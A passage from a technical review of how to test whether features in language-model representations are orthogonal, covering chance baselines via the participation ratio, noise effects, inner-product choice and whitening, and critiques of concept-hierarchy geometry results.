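To see by how much, choose coordinates that are uncorrelated with each other, and let λᵢ be the variance of coordinate i. Suppose the vectors have mean zero, and take two of them, x and y, independently. Their dot product is the sum of the terms xᵢyᵢ. When it is squared, the products of different terms average to zero, and each xᵢ²yᵢ² averages λᵢ². The squared dot product therefore averages Σλᵢ², while the squared length of each vector averages Σλᵢ. If the lengths do not vary much, the variance of the cosine is approximately

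Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²

The inverse of this fraction is the participation ratio, a common measure of the effective number of dimensions a set of vectors is spread over. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, write it equivalently as the square of the average squared length, divided by the average squared dot product. *ABID* (2020) uses the same relation to estimate the dimension of a dataset from the angles between its points.

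The corrected baseline for the cosine thus has a standard deviation of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio. For vectors in 2,048 dimensions with a participation ratio of 50, this is 0.14 instead of 0.022. A cosine of 0.05 then looks quite different:

| Participation ratio in 2,048 dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Size of 0.05 in standard deviations | Random pairs with a larger cosine, ignoring sign |
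|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 73% |

The two vectors are suspiciously aligned under the first baseline but slightly closer to orthogonal than a typical pair under the last. One pair is weak evidence in either case, but when a study measures many pairs, the choice of baseline can determine whether it finds evidence for or against orthogonality. For example, if thousands of pairs had a root-mean-square cosine of 0.05, the vectors would overlap more than twice as much as chance predicts under the first baseline and only about a third as much as chance predicts under the last.

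Measurements suggest that this correction is often large. In Oskin's 768-dimensional models, the participation ratio of the residual stream fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the output. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.12, compared with 0.036 for evenly spread vectors. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured subspaces in 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and found that the subspaces' participation ratios did not rise with the width of the residual stream. Those subspaces were selected parts of the activations, so the result may not hold for the whole stream. If it does, 1/√d understates the overlap expected by chance by a larger factor as models get wider.

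This problem also affects significance tests. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a threshold of three standard deviations for cosines between 768-dimensional text embeddings, which is 0.108 if the embeddings are evenly spread. If their participation ratio were 50, the same test would need a threshold of 0.42.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked their chance baseline empirically in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They found that adjacent layers of several language models often write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, and they counted any cosine of −0.1 or lower as a correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero if all directions are equally likely. But they are not equally likely, because 500 to 800 dimensions held 80% of the variance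 in each layer's output. The researchers therefore also compared the outputs of adjacent layers on different tokens, which keeps the uneven spread but removes any correction of one particular output by the next layer. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the theoretical value, so −0.1 was only about three standard deviations from zero. Most corrections had cosines between −0.15 and −0.25, which are unusual by either standard.

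The participation ratio is a limited correction because it gives the variance of the cosine but not the shape of its distribution. According to *Axis Tour* (2024), the distribution approaches a normal curve only if no single coordinate dominates the dot product. Some models violate this condition badly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large individual activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while Llama-3-8B needed hundreds. If a single direction accounts for 90% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most 1.2, and most pairs of activations have cosines near 1 or −1.

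Vectors also depart from the baseline when their mean is not zero, because a large common component makes them point in similar directions. ReLU outputs, for example, are never negative. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, two lists of ReLU outputs have an expected cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32, however many dimensions there are. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that cosines between transformer representations are far larger than those between evenly spread random vectors. Subtracting the average activation removes the common component. Taking a difference of means also removes it, because both means contain it.

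Researchers must also choose which vectors to compute the participation ratio from. Feature directions may be spread more or less evenly than the activations that contain them, so using the activations may give the wrong baseline. Using the feature vectors under test would be circular, because for vectors of length 1 with mean zero, the inverse of the participation ratio equals the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. The baseline would therefore always match the data, apart from these self-pairs. The baseline needs to come from comparable vectors that lack the structure in question, such as differences between randomly chosen groups of texts.

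The self-pairs also bias estimates from small samples. Chun and colleagues show that when all coordinates but only P vectors are available, the inverse of the estimated ratio is roughly 1/P plus the inverse of the true ratio. With 100 vectors and a true ratio of 50, the usual formula gives about 33. This would raise the predicted standard deviation of the cosine from 0.14 to 0.17 and make real vectors look more orthogonal relative to chance than they are. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the self-pairs.

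Whitening the vectors gives them equal variance in every direction, which removes the uneven spread. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), the cosines of 10,000 random pairs of whitened 300-dimensional word vectors had a variance of 1/310, close to the 1/300 that theory predicts.

Orthogonal subspaces are even harder to obtain by chance when vectors are spread unevenly, because the effective number of dimensions is smaller. Suppose the vectors in a 768-dimensional model spread evenly over only 128 dimensions. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of this smaller space each span half of its dimensions, and Aubrun proves that for large dimensions the principal angles between such subspaces are spread uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees. The smallest angle is then close to 0 degrees, compared with 56 degrees in the full 768 dimensions.

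### Noise makes estimated directions look orthogonal

Even when two features truly overlap, imprecise estimates can make them appear nearly orthogonal. Suppose that a researcher estimates a feature's vector m by averaging n examples, each of which equals m plus random noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate. The noise in the average has variance s²/n per coordinate, so it adds ds²/n to the expected squared length of the estimate. If the noise is independent for two features, it adds nothing to the expected dot product of their estimates. The estimates are longer but their dot product is the same, so the cosine shrinks. For two features whose vectors have the same length |m|, the measured cosine is approximately the true cosine multiplied by

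|m|² / (|m|² + ds²/n)

Take |m| = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 2,048. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate may seem small, but over 2,048 coordinates it gives each example a noise vector of length 4.5, which is much longer than the feature vector itself. With 20 examples, the factor is 1/(1 + 1.024), or 0.49, and a true cosine of 0.4 is measured as about 0.2:

| Examples per feature | Factor | Measured value of a true cosine of 0.4 |
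|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

With five examples, an angle of 66 degrees appears to be 85 degrees. The effect also grows with the dimension if the noise per coordinate stays the same. In 4,096 dimensions, the measured cosine would fall to 0.13 with 20 examples. A wider model could therefore appear to have more orthogonal features only because the study used the same number of examples for each model.

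Researchers can measure this loss by estimating the same feature twice from separate examples. The two estimates share the true vector but not the noise, so their expected cosine is approximately the factor by which noise shrinks the measured cosine between features. If the two estimates of each feature have a cosine of 0.49, dividing a measured cosine of 0.2 between the features by 0.49 recovers the true value of about 0.4. When the two features have different factors, the divisor is the square root of their product. Chun and colleagues use a similar idea to remove noise from the participation ratio, multiplying values from two independent trials so that the noise averages out. Without such a check, a cosine near zero may mean only that the estimates are poor.

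Principal component analysis estimates the directions of greatest variance from a sample, and an estimated direction can overlap with the wrong true one. *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues* (2017) bounds the probability that this overlap exceeds a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples and to the square of the gap between the two directions' variances. When two directions have nearly the same variance, the analysis may therefore mix them almost arbitrarily, even if it identifies the plane they span quite well. Angles between individual components are then less reliable than angles between the subspaces that contain them.

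Noise can also make two vectors look more aligned than they are if both estimates share it. Suppose a study computes two concept vectors by the difference of means and subtracts the average of the same neutral texts each time. Any error in this average enters both vectors with the same sign. If there were no features at all, and all three averages had equal and independent noise, the two vectors would still have an expected cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Using a separate set of neutral texts for each concept removes this spurious alignment.

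## Which inner product defines a right angle

Comparing an angle with its chance value assumes that the angle is well defined. Angles depend on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but for some of the vectors in a language model, the training objective gives no reason to prefer it.

### Changing coordinates changes angles

Every inner product on a d-dimensional space has the form

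⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a symmetric matrix for which ⟨u, u⟩ is positive whenever u is not zero. Two vectors are orthogonal under this inner product if ⟨u, v⟩ = 0. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Any other choice is the dot product in different coordinates, because M always equals AᵀA for some invertible matrix A, and uᵀAᵀAv is the dot product of Au and Av.

Suppose a network represents "about cats" as the vector (1, 0) and "cheerful" as (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. The linear map that sends (x, y) to (x − 0.75y, 1.25y) leaves the first vector unchanged and moves the second to (0, 1), so the two features become orthogonal. The same map can also make orthogonal vectors non-orthogonal. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at a right angle, but the map sends (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1.25), which is 121 degrees from (1, 0).

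The map is invertible, so the activations hold the same information as before. If every activation h becomes Ah, a probe vector p must become A⁻ᵀp to keep its readings the same, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. In the example, the probe vector (1, −0.75), which reads the cat feature without interference, becomes (1, 0), which is now also the feature's representation vector. The two vectors were 37 degrees apart in the old coordinates.

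The same trick works for any set of linearly independent vectors, since we can always choose coordinates in which they lie along the axes. Any 4,096 linearly independent features in a 4,096-dimensional model are therefore exactly orthogonal under some inner product. Showing that features are orthogonal in this sense is uninformative unless researchers choose the inner product without fitting it to those features.

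### The output layer leaves the coordinates open

A language model computes the probability of each token y from the token's unembedding vector g(y) and the context vector l(x) of the text x so far:

P(y | x) = exp(l(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(l(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Now choose any invertible matrix A and any vector c, and replace g(y) with A(g(y) − c) and l(x) with A⁻ᵀl(x). The new dot product is

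A⁻ᵀl(x) · A(g(y) − c) = l(x)·g(y) − l(x)·c

The last term is the same for every token, so it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−l(x)·c). This factor cancels, leaving every probability unchanged.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. It therefore cannot determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Other parts of training may still favour some coordinates over others. Weight decay, for instance, penalises vector lengths, which A can change.

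Jiang and colleagues first derive a right angle between a change of context for one concept and a difference between tokens for another. This right angle doesn't depend on the coordinates, because A⁻ᵀ and A cancel in the dot product. But claims about orthogonal features usually concern the angle between two token differences or between two changes of context, which does depend on the coordinates.

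### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on meaning. They treat a concept as an aspect of the output that can change on its own, and specify it with pairs of words that differ only in that aspect, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the value of one restricts the value of the other. Causally separable concepts need not be statistically independent in ordinary text.

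A causal inner product is defined as one under which the token differences of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Because this orthogonality holds by definition, experiments can only test whether a particular inner product, chosen some other way, meets the definition.

Such an inner product would also link probe vectors to representation vectors. The direction of the token differences for concept W, p_W, acts as a probe vector because its dot product with the context vector gives the log odds of one token against another, such as "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor. The representation vector a_W is the change of context that alters W and nothing separable from it. Therefore a_W·p_W is positive, and a_W·p_Z is zero for every concept Z separable from W.

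If M defines a causal inner product, the vector Mp_W also meets both conditions. Its dot product with p_W is ⟨p_W, p_W⟩, which is positive, and its dot product with p_Z is ⟨p_Z, p_W⟩, which is zero by definition. If p_W and the directions of d − 1 concepts separable from W span the space, only one direction can meet these conditions, so a_W is a positive multiple of Mp_W. Multiplying by M turns a probe vector into a representation vector, and in coordinates where the causal inner product is the dot product, the two vectors point in the same direction.

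These probe vectors come from word pairs, so they can differ from trained probes. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could include some of the gender direction, but the average difference between French words and their English translations would not.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would require reliable directions for a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn from the vocabulary with equal probability, regardless of how often those words occur in text. For example, knowing that such a word is French would help little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman.

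Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, counting each token once. The covariance between a_W·g and a_Z·g is a_WᵀΣa_Z, which is proportional to p_WᵀMΣMp_Z. The assumption requires this to be zero whenever p_WᵀMp_Z is zero. M = Σ⁻¹ satisfies this requirement because then MΣM = M.

Other matrices also qualify. Park and colleagues prove that if the columns of G are the directions of d mutually separable concepts that span the space, scaled to length 1 under a causal inner product, then GᵀΣ⁻¹G must be a diagonal matrix D with positive entries. They have no principle for choosing D, so they set it to the identity, which gives

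⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

For any D, the entries off the diagonal are zero, so these d concepts are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹ anyway.

Using this inner product is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking dot products. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) notes that infinitely many whitening maps exist, but they differ only by rotations or reflections, which preserve angles. Whitening also makes the result independent of the arbitrary choice of coordinates, because if g becomes A(g − c), then Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the factors of A cancel in uᵀΣ⁻¹v. The result still depends on counting every token once. Weighting tokens by their frequency would give a different inner product that is equally independent of the coordinates.

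### The experiments on word pairs

Park and colleagues tested this inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents text in 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation, countries and their capitals, and translations between languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

They first checked whether the differences between paired words for a concept point the same way. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and compared that average with the left-out pair's difference. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with this average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

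Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product between all 351 pairs of concepts, after scaling each direction to length 1. Most values were close to zero, but related concepts formed visible blocks, such as the ten verb concepts and the four translation concepts. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. They suggest French–Spanish is an exception because the two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

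Some of the block structure arises simply because the differences being compared share a word or language. For example, "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" share a starting word. If the vectors of the three words are mutually orthogonal and equally long, the two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Likewise, English-to-French should overlap with French-to-German but not with German-to-Spanish, as Park and colleagues found. Overlap between concepts that share no words or languages is better evidence of learned structure.

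In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product too, which surprised Park and colleagues. They suggest that the initial weights or some side effect of training may have spread the unembedding vectors almost evenly. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. For example, the direction from common to uncommon words overlapped with many separable concepts under the dot product, but much less under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings, but the dot product did not.

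The concept directions also worked as probes. The French-to-Spanish direction separated contexts from French and Spanish Wikipedia, and the gender direction did not. This supports the claim that token differences act as probe vectors. It does not test the causal inner product, because the dot product between a context and a token difference is the same in any coordinates.

Another experiment did use the causal inner product. Park and colleagues multiplied the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ and added the result to the context vectors of 15 texts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king". When the added vector was largest, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five.

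The unchanged odds are not independent evidence of orthogonality. Adding αΣ⁻¹p_W to a context changes the log odds of "King" against "king" by exactly α times the causal inner product of p_W with g("King") − g("king"), so the experiment measures the same kind of number as the comparison of concept directions. Park and colleagues also found that gender and English-to-French were uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This check measures the same kind of number too, because the covariance is the causal inner product when a_W = Σ⁻¹p_W.

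*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairs of eight European languages and three other concepts. When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were nearly orthogonal in most cases. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce this near-orthogonality in a high-dimensional space, so they focus on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Adding the directions to contexts shifted the models' log odds for many concepts but had limited effects on the text they generated.

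### An inner product that varies with the context

Odds between two tokens can also stay constant while their probabilities change a great deal. If "friend" becomes much more likely, "King" and "king" can both become less likely without any change in the odds between them. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, three of whom also worked on the causal inner product, criticise the earlier tests for this reason. They propose measuring the distance between two contexts by how much the models' output probabilities differ, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change δ to the context vector, this is approximately

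½ δᵀC(x)δ

where C(x) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability after the text x.

C(x) defines an inner product for changes of context, but it varies from text to text, so two changes can be orthogonal after one text but not after another. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, C(x) is close to zero in most directions, so large changes in those directions may have little effect.

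The fixed matrix Σ is the special case of C(x) in which all tokens are equally likely. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses Σ to measure the lengths of activation differences, as an alternative to ordinary length. But tokens are almost never equally likely in real text, so right angles under Σ may not keep concepts separate in actual predictions. In experiments on Gemma-3-4B and an image-and-text model, Park, Nief and colleagues found that steering with C(x), recomputed at each step, disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding a fixed vector did.

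### What whitening does to any set of vectors

Whitening makes vectors more orthogonal on average whatever they represent. Let w₁, …, w_N be the unembedding vectors of N tokens after subtracting their mean and whitening them. As *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) sets out, two identities then hold exactly: the average of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ is the identity matrix, and the average squared length is d. For any vector u, the average of (u·wⱼ)² over all tokens is therefore

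uᵀ(average of wⱼwⱼᵀ)u = |u|²

Suppose the whitened vectors all have the same length, which must then be √d. Dividing by the squared lengths |u|² and d shows that the squared cosine between u and the tokens averages 1/d, whatever the direction of u. If u is itself one of the tokens, one of these N squared cosines is its value of 1 with itself. Leaving this out gives an average of

(N/d − 1)/(N − 1) = (N − d)/(d(N − 1))

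This is the smallest average that N vectors can have in d dimensions. Whitening thus forces equal-length vectors to the minimum:

| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Root-mean-square cosine after whitening | Same for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,000 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The derivation does not depend on what the model learned, so an untrained model would give the same values, as would a trained model with its vectors assigned to the wrong tokens. Real whitened vectors differ in length, but the average squared cosine, including self-pairs, is still exactly 1/d if we weight each pair by the product of the two squared lengths.

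The result extends to concept directions. Differences between randomly chosen tokens also have a root-mean-square cosine of about 1/√d after whitening, so lists of random word pairs in LLaMA-2 would typically have cosines of around 0.016. Near-zero values between separable concepts are therefore weak evidence for the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch. Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the proofs cover only the last layer of a model. The problem also affects *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which looks for right angles between whitened concepts in a hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles occur "practically everywhere".

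However, whitening determines only the average overlap, and individual pairs can still overlap strongly. If Gemma's 256,000 tokens lay along 2,048 perpendicular axes, with about 125 tokens on each axis and half pointing each way, the root-mean-square cosine would still be 0.022, although every pair would be either orthogonal or parallel. Large overlaps after whitening can therefore be evidence of structure even when the average is uninformative.

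Whitening is even less informative when researchers compute it from the concept vectors they are testing. If 27 linearly independent vectors lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, subtracting their mean and whitening them within the space they span makes the cosine between every pair exactly −1/26, or about −0.04. Park, Choe and Veitch avoided this by using the whole vocabulary. As another safeguard, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* generates random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones and whitens them in the same way. Any difference between the two sets must then come from something other than the covariance or the whitening.

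Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the directions in Σ matter when transferring concept vectors between languages. In 17 models, they compared transfer without whitening to transfer whitened with Σ, and to transfer whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances along random directions. Whitening with Σ beat the unwhitened method 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the fake matrix beat it 51.0% of the time. Since neither version helped, the experiment is little evidence either way on whether separable concepts are orthogonal, but it gives no sign that whitening uncovers a geometry shared between languages.

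### Which properties survive a change of coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about representations should specify which changes of coordinates leave it true. They classify common measurements accordingly:

| Change of coordinates | Properties that survive it |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank of the centred activations; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of the overlap between two subspaces |
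| Rotation, reflection and scaling by the same factor in every direction | Cosine similarity, orthogonality, principal angles, participation ratio |
| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

Feature groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces may no longer do so after an invertible linear map, but their subspaces remain linearly independent, which means that no nonzero vector in one is a sum of vectors from the others. This is enough to recover each group's contribution with suitable probe vectors.

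The last row matters for methods that search for features. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce squared reconstruction error, so stretching some directions changes which errors count most. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no meaningful features, and takes this as evidence that the dot product does not suit those vectors.

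Some changes of coordinates can be made by changing a model's weights, without altering its architecture. An attention head multiplies the activation of one token by a matrix W_Q to get a query and the activation of another by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key determines how strongly the head attends from one token to the other. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, preserves all these dot products, and therefore the function the model computes, but can change the angles between keys. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key turns the orthogonal keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are 127 degrees apart.

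The function a model computes therefore does not determine the angles between its keys or between its queries. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This restricts the choice of Λ, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair of coordinates can still have its own scale, so the angles remain arbitrary.

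The problem can affect practical methods such as KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different keys for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues, who discuss this case, suggest comparing keys by the average squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other, which is the same in any coordinates.

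Angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary, because changing Λ affects only the queries and keys. Many models also divide the residual stream by its length before passing it to a layer. A rotation preserves this length, but most other linear maps do not, so they would change the model's outputs unless changes elsewhere in the model compensated for them.

One reply to Yao and colleagues is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about that model. They accept this, but argue that the angles are properties of the weights and the training procedure, not of the function the model computes. Researchers should therefore show that the angles recur across training runs before generalising from them. The need for this check is supported by the difference between LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B under the dot product. It is also supported by the small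 networks whose patterns of overlap agreed closely across random starts only when their inputs were correlated.

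## The dispute over concept hierarchies

Near-right angles between whitened concept directions are weak evidence of learned structure, but a hierarchy of concepts allows a more specific prediction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues derive that the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", is exactly perpendicular to the differences between the vectors for its kinds, such as "mammal" and "bird". Critics then obtained similar right angles from meaningless word lists and from an untrained model. Much of the disagreement is about how to estimate a concept's vector from a list of words.

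### Giving a concept vector a length

The causal inner product was designed for concepts defined by word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Many concepts have no such pairs. For the concept "animal", for example, no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". Park and colleagues instead define a concept by the set of tokens that have a given attribute. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set of mammal words lies inside that of animal words.

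They also place stricter requirements on a representation vector. Adding the vector for "animal" to a context must make animal words more likely without changing separable concepts, such as the language of the text. It must also leave the relative odds of subordinate concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", unchanged, because otherwise the vector would mix "animal" with a more specific concept.

This requirement fixes the vector's dot products with the tokens. Let g(y) be the whitened unembedding vector of token y, and let u be the direction for "animal", with length 1. Adding u to a context changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by u·(g(dog) − g(cat)), which must be zero. So u·g(y) has the same value for every animal word. By the same argument, it has a single value for all other words, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. This gives

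u·g(y) = b for animal words

u·g(y) = 0 for all other words

where b is positive. Park and colleagues define the vector for "animal" as v = bu, so that its length is b. For any animal word, v·g(y) is then b², which is also |v|². Dividing v·g(y) by |v|² gives 1 for animal words and 0 for the rest. They don't expect a trained model to satisfy this exactly, only that the values will cluster around 1 and 0.

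### Four right angles

From these definitions, Park and colleagues prove four relations:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| A parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself | animal ⟂ mammal − animal |
| A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children | animal ⟂ bird − mammal |
| The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant ⟂ bird − mammal |
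| Successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal | mammal − animal ⟂ dog − mammal |

The proof starts with the difference mammal − animal. This vector has one dot product with every mammal word, another with every other animal word, and zero with all remaining words. Adding it to a context vector therefore changes only the odds among these three groups, including the odds of mammals versus other animals. This contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, mammal − animal is therefore orthogonal to the animal vector.

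Written as an equation, the parent–child relation is

v_animal · v_mammal = |v_animal|²

The same equation holds for birds, and subtracting one equation from the other gives the relation between a parent and two of its children. The last relation in the table follows by multiplying out the product and applying the equation to each pair.

In the theory, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it, so the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not orthogonal to each other. Their cosine similarity is |v_animal|/|v_mammal|, which is positive. Park and colleagues point out that this could cause problems when sparse autoencoders are used to find separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird". These vectors would overlap heavily, whereas "animal", "mammal − animal" and "bird − animal" would separate the general concept from its refinements.

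A concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, forms a polytope, a shape with one corner for each value. Park and colleagues prove that this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four, if the model can produce every possible set of probabilities for the values. The edges of the triangle for mammals, birds and fish are then orthogonal to the vector for "animal".

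### The WordNet experiments

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose representations have 2,048 dimensions. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "dog" appears under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Each concept's word list included the words for all the concepts below it, with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

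To estimate a vector, they computed the average m and covariance C of the whitened token vectors on a concept's list. They then took

u ∝ C⁻¹m

v = (u·m)u

with u scaled to length 1. This is a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the words on the list have a large average but vary little. With far fewer words than dimensions, C is hard to estimate, so they used a standard correction that pulls it towards equal variance in all directions. If the variance were exactly equal, v would simply be the average m.

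Park and colleagues tested whether the vectors work for words not used to estimate them. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The projections, divided by |v|², were close to 1 for most concepts and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled which token had which vector, the projections of the held-out words also fell to about 0. The words for a real concept therefore share a component that an arbitrary set of words does not.

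They also measured how adding the difference between two parents changes the log odds between words:

| Vector added to the context | Change between words for the two parents | Change between words for two children |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

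The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over pairs of words. The average odds between mammals and reptiles hardly changed, but a typical pair shifted by about 1.2, which multiplies or divides its odds by more than three. As in the experiment with "King" and "king", these changes are the same whatever text comes before the word.

Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent and the difference child − parent. The cosines were close to zero for nouns and verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to zero.

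### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, argues that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on new word lists. One set of lists covered emotions, such as joy and sadness. Another contained five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated things each. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

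Park and colleagues projected all tokens onto a plane spanned by two concept vectors, such as "animal" and "mammal". The words for each concept formed a separate cloud, and the clouds lay at right angles, as the theory predicts. Golechha and colleagues obtained similar plots for emotions and for nonsense concepts. When they replaced Gemma's vectors with random ones, the animal categories still showed right angles and formed polytopes.

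These pictures look convincing for any word list because they show the same words that produced the vectors. Suppose a concept's vector v is the average of 100 unrelated whitened token vectors g(y) in 2,048 dimensions. The average of v·g(y) over those tokens is |v|², so their normalized projections, v·g(y)/|v|², average exactly 1, whatever the words mean. Other tokens have normalized projections around 0, with a standard deviation of √(100/2048), or 0.22. The two groups separate clearly, even though v would be useless for any new word in the category.

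Park and colleagues held out no words for these plots or for the log odds in the table above. For two unrelated nonsense categories of 100 words each, plain averages would shift the log odds between the categories by about 6.4. Between two subgroups of one category, the average shift would be about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. They reported this pattern for plants and animals. Whether their 5.13 exceeds chance depends on how many words were on the two lists. The test with held-out words avoids this problem.

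The polytopes are even easier to obtain. Three vectors form a triangle unless they end on one line, and k random vectors form a simplex whenever there are at least k dimensions. Other concepts would be expected to lie outside the shape anyway, because a triangle has only two dimensions and a random vector in 2,048 dimensions has zero probability of landing on it. Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, which leads to the prediction that a category's words will gather at its corner. In practice the words were somewhat scattered. Even a nonsense category's words would gather at its corner if the same words had been used to compute its vector, so the corners need testing with held-out words too.

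### A hierarchy made of six letters

Golechha and colleagues also give a small example in which a made-up hierarchy has the predicted geometry. The model in the example has six dimensions and a vocabulary of six letters, a to f. If whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal, we can give them length 1 and place each on its own axis. The example ignores the small negative overlaps left by subtracting the mean. The letters a, b and c are called "bleggs", and d, e and f are called "rubes". The bleggs are divided into three kinds with one letter each: a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip".

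If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

blegg = (a + b + c)/3

lant = a

The dot product of the two is 1/3, because only the a terms overlap. The squared length of blegg is 3 × (1/3)², which is also 1/3. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the parent–child relation holds exactly for categories that mean nothing.

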